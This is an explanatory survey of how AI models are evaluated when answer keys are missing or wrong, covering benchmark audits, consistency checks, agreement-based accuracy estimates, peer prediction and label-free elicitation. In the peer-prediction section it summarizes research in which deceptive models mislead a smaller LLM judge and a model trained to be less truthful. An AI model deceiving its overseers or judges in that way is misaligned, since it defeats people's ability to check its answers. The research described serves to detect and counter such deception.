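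Developers can also train on what visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When the researchers raised the share of such data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts with a language model as the judge, so the result may not carry over to human voters. Still, the result suggests that developers can get valuable training material from a benchmark without an answer key, provided somebody else supplies the judgements.

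### How buyers use a score

People who choose models for practical work seem to trust benchmarks mainly for ruling models out. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *More than Marketing?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks in research, product development or policy, or had decided against using them. A low score could stop a model from being deployed, but a high score didn't guarantee that anyone would use it. Academics were mostly content with public benchmarks as a measure of research progress. People in product and policy work often found them too unlike their actual tasks, and built their own tests or assessed the models in some other way.

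This is a small sample from September 2024, and the models have changed a lot since, but the reasoning should still apply. A company with 30 candidate models can't practically try each one on real work for a month, so it needs a quick way to reject most of them. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate, as long as it rarely rejects the best choice. After that, a buyer has good reason to run slower tests on the remaining models. Hardy and colleagues mention research on five AI tools in a US hospital, none of which performed as well as their accuracy against experts' labels had suggested.

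Quick grading therefore helps a buyer most at the start of the process. A new label-free method is also most likely to be useful then, because a mistake at that stage does less harm than a mistake in the final choice.

### When checking costs more than the work

Buyers have to check a model's work after they buy it, too. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build an economic model around this cost. They compare the cost of having a machine do a task with the cost of having a person verify the result. More computing power and knowledge drive the first cost down. The second depends on human time:

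$$c_H = w(S)\cdot\frac{t}{S}$$

Here $t$ is the time it takes for the truth about an outcome to emerge, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. $S$ is the checker's experience and $w(S)$ is the checker's wage. Experience shortens the check but raises the wage. Suppose a novice with $S = 1$ earns $60 an hour and an expert with $S = 2$ earns $150. If $t$ is one hour, the novice's check costs $60 and the expert's costs $75, even though the expert is effectively twice as fast.

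Catalini and colleagues treat a task as safe to automate when the machine costs less than human labour and checking its work costs less than a budget that reflects the task's value. They call the share of tasks that meet both conditions the verifiable share. In their model, only machine labour on these tasks adds to useful output, so a cheaper machine adds little if nobody can afford to check its work. They think this explains why AI first caught on in chat, images and short pieces of code, where a user can judge the result in seconds.

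Companies still use AI where checking its work is expensive. Catalini and colleagues expect competition to push companies to deploy work they can't afford to verify, and hidden errors to build up as a result. They don't think having AI check AI solves this, because the two may miss the same errors.

The model is theoretical, and some of its assumptions are too strict. It assigns no value to unverified work, but a correct translation is useful whether or not anyone checks it. It also includes the checker's wage for the whole time it takes to learn the outcome, although an investor can do other things while waiting to see whether a company succeeds. Even without these assumptions, if checking an answer costs more than the answer is worth, a buyer has to trust it or do without.

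A benchmark with stored answers can spare buyers some of the work of checking a model's output. If a model is right on 99% of similar questions, a buyer may decide to rely on that result instead of checking thousands of answers individually. This works only if the benchmark resembles the buyer's own questions, and the most valuable questions are often ones that nobody has an answer key for.

### What governments ask for

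Stored answers also help public agencies and outside auditors defend their findings if a company disputes them, because a second auditor with the same questions and answer key should get nearly the same score. Even so, the main government documents don't require known answers.

The closest thing to US guidance on the subject is NIST's draft AI 800-2, which covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models. It is voluntary, and the public had until the end of March 2026 to comment. According to Princeton University's comments, the draft asks evaluators to define clear objectives and then choose benchmarks that meet them. Evaluators could therefore use a label-free test if it suits the objective.

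The Princeton comments criticize the draft for concentrating on what models can do, and urge NIST to make reliability a separate objective because accuracy isn't enough. Some aspects of reliability, such as whether a model gives the same answer twice, can be measured without an answer key. If NIST accepted this advice, its guidance would give evaluators a reason to run some tests that don't need an answer key, though probably alongside an ordinary accuracy test.

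NIST's statistical work comes closer to assuming that answers are known. In a companion report, AI 800-3, NIST proposes better ways to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores, partly for people who buy AI systems. The methods need a verdict on each answer but don't depend on where the verdict comes from. However, NIST demonstrates them with 22 models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, which all have stored answers, so a reader who copies the examples will start with an answer key.

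NIST has also returned to something like its role in the speech contests of the 1980s. In July 2026, NIST (2026) published the plan for a programme in which developers can volunteer their models for testing on data they haven't seen. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the institute supplies common data, metrics and scoring. Keeping the data secret protects the questions as well as any stored answers, so a label-free test would benefit too.

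The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. For models that may pose systemic risks, its examples of suitable methods include benchmarks, sets of questions and answers, simulations, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a task. The code also calls for some open-ended testing, which can't rely entirely on a list of expected answers. But it calls for evaluations to be rigorous and reproducible, and a company can show this most easily with a fixed test.

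The July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science doesn't cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret its results, or adversarial testing. An evaluator who follows it will mostly run tests that others designed, and most of the available ones have an answer key.

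## How human answer keys go wrong

Even a carefully reviewed answer key can contain far more mistakes than its makers expect. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem in FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems from Epoch AI. Epoch AI then estimated from second reviews of a random sample that about 5% of the problems needed correcting. In June 2026, after a more thorough audit, it reported errors in 42% of the problems.

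### What the FrontierMath audit found

A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a whole number, so marking is quick once somebody has worked out the correct answer.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and owns the 300 core problems it commissioned, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. When the benchmark launched in November 2024, Epoch didn't have the permission it needed from OpenAI to disclose this, and many of the contributors didn't know about the arrangement. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had solutions to 237 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and to 28 of the 48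 in Tier 4.

A company that holds the answers could train on them, but there is no clear sign that OpenAI did. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the Tier 1 to 3 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. In Tier 4, the figures were 25% and 55%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

Some errors were found because models had become good enough to contradict the answer key. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* mentions two problems on which Epoch had wrongly marked several models down. Then, in May 2026, Epoch announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid but promised a thorough human review before publishing new scores.

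The corrected version came out a month later. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed, which leaves 338. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that the models all score higher but rank much as before. Claude Fable 5 came first, with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

If all those errors had made it impossible to reach the stored answer, a model that made no mistakes would have scored about 58% on the old version. In October 2025, when models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, Greg Burnham of Epoch estimated that the models of the day could solve less than 70%, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Mistakes in the benchmark probably account for some of that apparent limit.

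### How auditors look for errors

In 2021 Curtis Northcutt, Anish Athalye and Jonas Mueller searched ten popular test sets, including ImageNet, for wrong labels. They used software to find labels that conflicted with a model's predictions, and crowdworkers checked those labels. Many later audits work similarly, because having experts recheck every item could cost nearly as much as remaking the key.

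Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong at Stanford use the results of earlier tests to find flawed benchmark questions (Stanford HAI, *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’*, 2025). Statistical methods pick out questions that an unusually large number of models get wrong. A language model then examines these questions and explains what might be wrong with them, and people review the questions it flags. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Some flaws were in the marking. For example, one benchmark rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00" because the stored answer was "$5".

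The 84% figure means the search raises few false alarms, not that it finds most of the errors. A study of MMLU, the multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, gives some idea of how many errors a search can miss. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder ran 12 models from three companies on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models agreed on an answer that differed from the key. Yue and Vance could settle 63 of these disputes, partly using an earlier expert review called MMLU-Redux, and the key was wrong in all 63.

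One question is about what happens to US net exports and GDP when someone imports an entertainment system from China. According to the answer key, both fall. The models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is correct because the purchase adds as much to consumer spending as it subtracts from net exports.

But MMLU-Redux had already corrected the keys for 85 of the 5,406 questions, and the models unanimously disagreed with the original key on only 34 of those. An auditor who relied on unanimity would have missed the other 51, or 60%. With the 29 additional errors that Yue and Vance found, at least 114 keys were wrong, about 2.1% of the total.

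Unanimous agreement among models can also lead an auditor to doubt a correct key, because models make the same mistakes. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on MMStar, a set of questions about images. When two of the models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time. If their errors had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 27%. On a very hard medical test, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) found that 79% of unanimous answers did not match the key. The key may be wrong in some of those cases, but assuming it is wrong in most of them would be reckless.

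Comparing an answer key with published research avoids this problem but takes longer. FutureHouse checked Humanity's Last Exam this way and estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

### How a faulty key can put the worse model first

A faulty key can put two models in the wrong order if one tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose that 6% of a key's answers are wrong. Model A is always right. Model B is right on 98% of the items the key has correct, and on the rest it gives the key's wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer otherwise. Model A would score 94% and Model B about 96%.

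| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Points from sound items (94% of the test) | 94.0 | 92.1 |
| Points from faulty items (6% of the test) | 0 | 3.6 |
| Score | 94.0% | 95.7% |
| True accuracy | 100% | 94.5% |

Model B comes first although it makes mistakes and Model A makes none. More generally, if a fraction $e$ of the key is wrong, a model that is right on a fraction $s$ of the sound items will outscore a perfect one when it repeats the key's mistakes at a rate $r$ of more than

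$$r > \frac{(1-s)(1-e)}{e}$$

With the figures above, this threshold is about 31%. A longer test makes the wrong order look more certain. By the usual formula for comparing two models, a gap of this size becomes statistically significant at about 700 questions.

Models are more likely to share an answer key's mistakes on multiple-choice tests, because there are only a few wrong options. On FrontierMath, a model that hasn't seen the solutions is very unlikely to arrive at the same wrong number as the key, which may be why the rankings barely moved after the audit.

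Revising a benchmark sometimes changes how models rank, though. Stanford HAI reports that DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place after one benchmark was revised. So even if an audit didn't change the rankings on one benchmark, a buyer can't assume the same of another.

### Mistakes, disagreements and questions beyond the experts

Correcting an answer key helps only if the question has one correct answer. *From Small to Large* (2026), a study of medical reasoning, includes an audit that separates wrong answers from other faults. Claude Opus 5.5 examined 612 questions without seeing which models had missed them, choosing its own answer to each before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, checked all 136 questions Claude had flagged, and 125 of the flags stood.

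The audit covered 445 questions on which the four leading models disagreed. It upheld 60 flags among these:

| Fault | Questions |
|---|---|
| The key is wrong | 4 |
| The key is outdated | 2 |
| Another answer is equally defensible | 15 |
| The question is ambiguous or flawed | 39 |

Only six of the 60 had a key that was plainly wrong or out of date. These judgements came from a model and clinicians have not yet checked them, so the exact split could change. Dropping all 125 flagged questions raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The ranking stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models were no longer tied.

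Wrong keys, ambiguous questions and model errors can be hard to tell apart without examining the questions themselves. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) examined three disputed questions from GPQA Diamond by hand. One probably had a wrong key, one was ambiguous, and the third had a correct key but a tempting wrong option that the models chose.

Experts can also disagree when the question is clear. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a meeting at Harvard where mathematicians spent two days grading AI-written proofs. They accepted a proof if its flaws were minor and probably easy to fix, as a journal would. Some proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain. More graders would give a better estimate of how mathematicians are divided over such a proof, but wouldn't make either side wrong.

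Experts can't reliably answer some questions in the time available. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues at Duke University, Amazon and Boston University studied this problem with research reports written by AI. Checking a single claim can take hours, and a report may contain hundreds of claims.

For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists with PhD-level training to check claims from reports on their own research topics. Each specialist had published at least one peer-reviewed paper in the area as first author. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the team already knew. The team made most of these by taking a real sentence and planting an error, such as a reversed cause and effect or a reference that didn't exist.

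The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of these claims were unsupported, so they probably accepted many of the planted errors. The specialists knew that the job included hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them, so carelessness is unlikely to be the main reason for their mistakes.

### Letting a model challenge the key

Huang and colleagues propose a method called audit-then-score, in which a model can dispute an answer before it loses the point. It works like this:

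1. Experts write a first version of the key, with a reason for each answer.
2. A model, called the challenger, checks the same claims. Where it disagrees with the key, it submits its own verdict and the evidence for it.
3. An auditor, usually an expert, compares the two arguments and changes the key if the challenger's is stronger.
4. The model is then marked against the revised key, and the old version stays on record.

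Over four rounds, with stronger challengers each time, the experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset* attributes this to a change in the experts' job. A person working from scratch has to find the evidence, interpret it and reach a verdict, while an auditor only has to compare two finished arguments.

That explanation is plausible, but some of the gain may have come from experts seeing the same claims twice or deferring to models that were often right. Giving experts a second attempt without a challenger would help show how much the second look mattered. The hidden claims were also easier to settle than many real ones, because the researchers had to be sure of the answers.

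The method also misses some errors, because the auditor sees only the items on which the challenger disagrees with the key. Suppose Model B from the example above is the only challenger and the auditor never makes a mistake. The auditor corrects the faulty items that Model B gets right, which are 2.4% of the test. Both models gain 2.4 points, so Model B's lead doesn't change. The auditor can find the remaining errors only with a challenger that doesn't share them, so the method depends heavily on the choice of challengers.

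Using AI systems to revise an answer key can also affect which systems score well on the finished benchmark. DeepFact-Eval, the team's own fact-checking system, scored 83.4%, against 69.1% for an earlier research system and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. Systems like it had helped revise the answers, which may have tilted the comparison in its favour, though Huang and colleagues report that it also did well on fact-checking datasets from other teams.

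### Better labels or none

So far, errors in answer keys seem to have led people mostly to get better labels. Epoch repaired FrontierMath instead of abandoning it, and in October 2026 it started Benchmark Reviews, a programme that audits other people's benchmarks (Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. He points to SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024 and retired in February 2026.

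Models have made this sort of repair much cheaper. At the rates used earlier, $95 an hour and 15 minutes per item, having an expert recheck all 5,406 MMLU questions would cost about $128,000. Rechecking only the 69 on which all 12 models disagreed with the key would cost about $1,600, a good price even though it would yield only some of the corrections.

The search itself needs no labels, but people use it to maintain an answer key. Huang and colleagues replaced the human auditor with an AI agent. They say the agent settled disputes successfully with both weaker and stronger challengers. If that result holds elsewhere, experts might only need to supply the hidden claims that test whether the process works.

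Benchmark owners still have little to gain from audits that publicize their mistakes. Koyejo calls the reaction to his team's work "mixed". He says most benchmark developers agree that measurements should be more reliable but are often reluctant to commit to continuous improvement.

Buying better labels only works if an expert can supply them. Burnham argued in May 2026 that the makers of new reasoning benchmarks must give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, or experts who are better than the models. For a later benchmark, FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI used verifiers, which mathematicians helped write, instead of stored answers.

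Neither approach can fix a badly worded question. If a medical question has two defensible answers, a model that always gives the same one is no better than a model that alternates between them, but a label-free score based on consistency would wrongly rank the first higher. In the medical audit, 54 of the 60 upheld flags on disputed questions were for ambiguity, flawed wording or a second defensible answer. Somebody would have to rewrite or drop those questions however the models were scored.

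## Scoring by consistency, agreement and prediction

An evaluator without an answer key has to compare a model's answers with something else. The evaluator can use logical rules to find answers that contradict each other, or use other models' answers to estimate roughly how often the model is right, as long as the models don't make the same mistakes. The evaluator can also test how well the model predicts each word of ordinary text before seeing it. These methods cost little per item, but each works only under certain assumptions.

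### Contradictions as proof of error

Suppose a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 70% and, in a separate conversation, puts the chance of no rain at 50%. The two forecasts should add up to 100% but add up to 120%, so at least one is off by ten percentage points or more, whatever the right probability is. A grader can detect this error without waiting to see whether it rains.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr use this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test models whose answers people can't easily grade. An evaluator chooses a rule that correct answers must obey, writes groups of questions that the rule connects, asks the model each question separately and counts how often the answers break the rule.

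They tried this in chess, forecasting and law. The best chess programs play far better than any person, so even a grandmaster can't reliably mark their judgements. But a person can tell that some positions are equivalent, such as a position and its mirror image once castling is no longer possible. The researchers found equivalent positions that a strong program evaluated in opposing ways. In forecasting, they asked GPT-4 how sports records would develop. A world record in the 100 metres can only stay the same or get faster, but some of GPT-4's forecasts moved back and forth over time. In the legal test, an AI judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

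Some of these rules are stronger than others. The chances of rain and no rain must add up to 100% by definition, but the rule that a longer criminal record shouldn't help a defendant is a human judgement about fairness. A consistency check doesn't require a known correct answer for each item, but it may still rely on people's opinions about how the answers should relate.

A contradiction also doesn't show which answer is wrong. Consistency is only weak evidence that answers are correct, because a chess program that rated every position as equal would pass every mirror test.

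A later paper by Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measures the size of a contradiction by how much a trader could earn from it. Suppose a forecaster gives both main parties a 60% chance of winning a US presidential election. A trader could sell the forecaster one contract on each party, at 60 cents per contract. Each contract pays $1 if its party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, making at least 20 cents whoever won.

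The researchers also compared forecasts with real outcomes using the Brier score, the average squared gap between a forecast and what happened (1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't). More consistent forecasters tended to have better Brier scores. This makes consistency a useful early sign of forecasting skill when outcomes are years away. The team released a set of consistency checks on questions that resolve in 2028.

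The relationship could weaken if developers started to aim for consistency. The forecaster in the rain example could change its forecasts to 60% and 40% without learning anything about the weather. It would then be perfectly consistent, but the average Brier score of the two forecasts would improve by only 0.01, whether or not it rained.

A model's contradictions can also be hard to interpret. In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave models a question and a proposed answer, then asked either whether the answer was correct or whether it was incorrect. They used AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, the models' stated verdicts scored only 0.665.

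The models' internal states contained better information. A simple formula applied to those states scored 0.815 on the ordinary question but 0.650 on the negated one. The researchers then compared the states that the same input produced under different instructions, found a small set of directions in which they differed, and removed those directions from the formula, which raised its score on the negated question to 0.802. The models could apparently still tell right answers from wrong ones when the question was negated, but often failed to express this.

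The cause of a wrong verdict doesn't matter to someone who only uses the final answer, but researchers should be careful about inferring from contradictions alone that a model lacks an ability. The formula can't replace an answer key, because Jang and colleagues used benchmark labels to fit it. Only the search for the directions to remove used no labels.

### Accuracy from agreement

When two models contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong. If they give different answers to 26% of the questions, and each question has one correct answer, their error rates must add up to at least 26%. This holds whatever caused the mistakes, but it gives only a minimum for their combined error rate. Estimating how often each model is right requires a further assumption.

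Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a general method for estimating true answers when observers disagree in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, using doctors who assessed the same patients as their example. The method starts with a guess at the true answers, such as the majority vote, and estimates each observer's error rates from it. It then revises the guess, giving more weight to the observers who seem more reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle.

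The arithmetic is simplest for yes/no questions. Let $p_i$ be the share of questions that model $i$ gets right, and $a_{ij}$ the share on which models $i$ and $j$ agree. Two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are independent,

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

which rearranges to

$$(2a_{ij} - 1) = (2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

One pair of models gives one equation with two unknowns, which isn't enough. Three models give three equations with three unknowns, and the solution for model 1 is

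$$(2p_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose models 1 and 2 agree on 74% of the questions, models 1 and 3 on 66%, and models 2 and 3 on 62%. The right-hand side is $0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$. Its square root is 0.8, so model 1 is right 90% of the time. The same steps give 80% for model 2 and 70% for model 3. An evaluator could get these figures without knowing any of the correct answers.

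The agreement rates would be the same if the models were right only 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the evaluator has to assume that the models do better than chance. The method also works only if they do much better than chance. If three models are each right 55% of the time, any two of them agree on only 50.5% of the questions. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error on that rate is about three percentage points, so the evaluator couldn't distinguish these models from ones that guess.

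The assumption most likely to fail is that the models make mistakes independently. Suppose a tenth of the test is trick questions that all three models get wrong, while the rest is as before. The models agree on every trick question, so their agreement rates rise even though their accuracy falls. Alternatively, only models 2 and 3 might share mistakes, perhaps because the same company made both. They might then both be wrong on 13% of the questions, compared with 6% if their errors were independent.

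| Situation | | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| | Estimate | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| All three fail a further tenth | True accuracy | 81% | 72% | 63% |
| | Estimate | 90% | 83% | 74% |
| Models 2 and 3 share errors | True accuracy | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| | Estimate | 77% | 94% | 79% |

With the trick questions, every estimate is nine to eleven points too high, though the models stay in the right order. When only models 2 and 3 share errors, model 1 is ranked last even though it is the best. It disagrees with the others mostly because it is right more often, but the errors that models 2 and 3 share count as agreement and raise their scores.

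Adding a fourth model provides a partial check on whether the models' errors are independent. Four models have six agreement rates but only four unknown accuracies, so if the errors are independent, one set of accuracies should account for all six rates. If no set does, some errors are probably related. With only three models, the equations will usually have a solution even when the errors are related. The check can also miss a shared weakness if the models are all about equally accurate, because each pair then agrees about equally often and a single set of accuracies can still account for the rates.

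There is good evidence that language models share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard's data, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had four options and the models picked wrong answers at random, they would match about a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

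In the 2026 audits of image and medical questions, models also often agreed on the same wrong answer. These studies mostly measure whether models choose the same wrong option, while the yes/no formula depends on whether they fail the same questions, which they can do by choosing different wrong options. But the formula breaks on prompts that nearly every model fails, like one in Humanity's First Exam. An evaluator can reduce the problem by choosing models with different designs and training data. If the best models' errors are becoming more alike, though, the method will get less reliable for the models that people find hardest to grade.

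### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Peer prediction also compares models' answers, but it scores each answer by how much it helps to predict what other models said. Economists first developed such methods to get honest responses from people whose answers nobody could check. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) adapted one to language models.

The method works like this:

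1. Several models, called participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, called the expert, estimates the probability of the answer that one participant (the target) gave.
3. The expert sees a second participant's answer (the source's) and estimates the probability of the target's answer again.
4. The source gains points if the second probability is higher and loses points if it is lower.
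5. The process repeats until every participant has been both source and target with every expert. With $n$ participants and $m$ experts, this takes $n^2m$ rounds.

If $A_s$ is the source's answer and $A_t$ is the target's, the source's score for a round is

$$\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t)$$

Suppose the question is whether a drug interaction is dangerous. Each participant privately concludes "yes" half the time, and any two of them agree 80% of the time. Before seeing the source's answer, the expert puts the chance that the target says "yes" at 50%. If the source says "yes", the expert raises this to 80%. If the target also said "yes", the source scores $\log 0.8 - \log 0.5 = 0.47$. If the target said "no", the source scores $\log 0.2 - \log 0.5 = -0.92$.

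A source that reports its own answer honestly scores 0.19 on average. An evasive, uninformative reply leaves the probabilities unchanged and scores zero. A source that always says "yes" averages −0.22, and one that always reports the opposite of its own answer averages −0.64. In this example, honesty scores highest even though nobody knows whether the interaction is dangerous.

The experts also get scores, to give them a reason to report accurate probabilities. An expert's score is $\log \Pr(A_t \mid A_s) + \log \Pr(A_t)$, which is highest on average when both probabilities match how often the target gives that answer.

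Scoring by simple agreement would reward a model for copying the most common answer. Peer prediction can in principle reward a well-informed minority, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess which mistakes others will make. But this works only if they know how correct answers and common mistakes are related.

Qiu and colleagues restate a known theorem about this scoring method. If all participants and experts agree on the prior probability of each combination of private answers, then honest reporting is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them can expect to gain by being the only one to change its behaviour. No other equilibrium gives any of them a higher expected score.

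One of the theorem's two important limits is that dishonest behaviour may score just as well. In the drug example, if every participant reported the opposite of its own answer, their reports would still match 80% of the time, and every average score would stay the same. The theorem shows that honesty is one of the highest-scoring equilibria, but not that it is the only one.

The other limit of peer prediction is that it rewards participants for honestly reporting their own answers, which may be false. If all the participants learned the same medical myth from their training data, they can honestly report it and score well by predicting each other. Peer prediction is therefore better at catching a model that misreports its answer than a mistake that all the models share.

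The shared prior is also unrealistic, as Qiu and colleagues admit, because developers train models on different data. They prove a second theorem that allows different priors if the participants and experts are numerous enough and their priors are independent draws from the same population. Honesty is then nearly the best policy, in the sense that no one can expect to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by changing its behaviour. The size of the groups depends on two limits: $I_0$, on how much one answer can reveal about another, and $L_0$, on how far the priors can differ. If $K$ is the sum of these limits, the theorem needs the number of participants and the number of experts each to be at least

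$$\frac{16K}{\epsilon}\log\left(\frac{K}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails.

For a multiple-choice question with four options, with both limits set to 1, $\epsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 5%, the formula gives about 1,470 participants and as many experts. Fewer may be enough in practice, since the formula is only a sufficient condition. But only a few companies train leading models, and they use much of the same public text, so an evaluator would struggle to find anything like 1,470 independent priors.

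The experiments are still encouraging. The researchers compared peer prediction with a language model acting as judge, using models with between 135 million and 405 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and questions from 85 domains. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge did worse than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the difference in size was more than 100-fold, and it resisted deception better as the difference grew. It also improved with more participants and experts.

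They also used peer prediction to train an eight-billion-parameter model that had become less truthful after malicious training. They scored answers with an expert of only 135 million parameters, then trained the model on 120,000 pairs of high-scoring and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost truthfulness and worked better than training on the verdicts of a seven-billion-parameter judge.

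A weak expert can succeed in peer prediction because it only has to notice whether one answer makes another more likely. A judge has the harder task of deciding whether an answer is right, and a more capable model can mislead it with a persuasive argument. Lies may be less useful than honest answers for predicting other answers, particularly when the participants haven't coordinated their lies.

Peer prediction scores are relative, so they can rank participants but don't measure how often any of them is right. A model's score also depends on the other participants and the expert, which makes it hard to compare with a score from an earlier test.

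### Labels that fit together

A model can also produce its own answer key by searching for labels that are consistent with one another. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called Internal Coherence Maximization, mainly to train models without human labels, but it could also supply labels for a test.

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 proposed solutions to maths problems and wants to label each one true or false. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to do it. The method looks for a set of labels in which a language model can easily guess each label from all the others. Wen and colleagues call this mutual predictability and measure it as

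$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a solution, $y_i$ is its label, and $D \setminus (x_i,y_i)$ is the rest of the labelled set. If the labels separate correct solutions from incorrect ones, a model that has learned about mathematics should be able to predict $y_i$ from the rest of the set. It could not do this with random labels, because they would have no pattern.

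The trouble is that labelling every solution "true" is also very predictable. The method therefore subtracts a penalty for logical contradictions. For maths problems, the rule is that two different answers to the same problem can't both be true. The total score is

$$U(D) = \alpha\,\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts the contradictions and $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts against them. This rule rules out "true" for everything but not "false" for everything, so the method also depends on the search finding something better.

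Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so the search begins with a few random labels, often eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most likely, and changes other labels if necessary to remove contradictions. It keeps any change that raises $U(D)$. It sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it avoid getting stuck with poor early labels, but it does this less often as the search goes on.

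The method worked as well as training on correct labels for checking solutions to GSM8K maths problems and for judging claims from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. It beat training on labels from individual crowdworkers for choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The researchers found the results suspiciously good at first, so they removed all labels from the data file and ran the experiment again. One of them also reproduced the findings independently with different code.

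Tasks that people do badly are the most interesting ones for testing strong models. Five human annotators, shown one blog post by a man and one by a woman, correctly picked the man's post 60% of the time. Labels from the coherence method led to about 80% accuracy, the same as correct labels. These annotators would have written a much worse answer key than the one the model produced for itself.

The researchers also designed a task that should be impossible. They created pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as better. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and it did no better than guessing. Its labels may have been perfectly coherent, but coherence couldn't reveal an arbitrary preference that the model had no way of knowing.

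The same problem could affect a real test. Suppose a hospital wants brief answers to patients' questions, but a model rates answers as good only if they list every possible side effect. The model could label thousands of answers consistently by that standard, and the hospital would still not know which ones met its needs. The method works best for concepts that are prominent in what a model has already learned, such as mathematical correctness.

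The method may also work only for models that are already good enough. On TruthfulQA, it matched training on correct labels with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model but did somewhat worse with an eight-billion-parameter version. When the researchers used it to help train an assistant from Claude 4 Sonnet, the assistant was about as good overall as one that used Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on maths and coding.

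### Predicting text instead of answering questions

Pretraining loss is measured by comparing a model's predictions with existing text. In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge amount of text. An evaluator can then test how well it predicts text it hasn't seen. People wrote that text, but nobody has to label it, because the next token is already there to check each prediction against. Netflix's film ratings were similar, since customers had supplied them for their own reasons.

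To explain the calculation, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The evaluator gives the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss is the average over all $N$ tokens in the test text:

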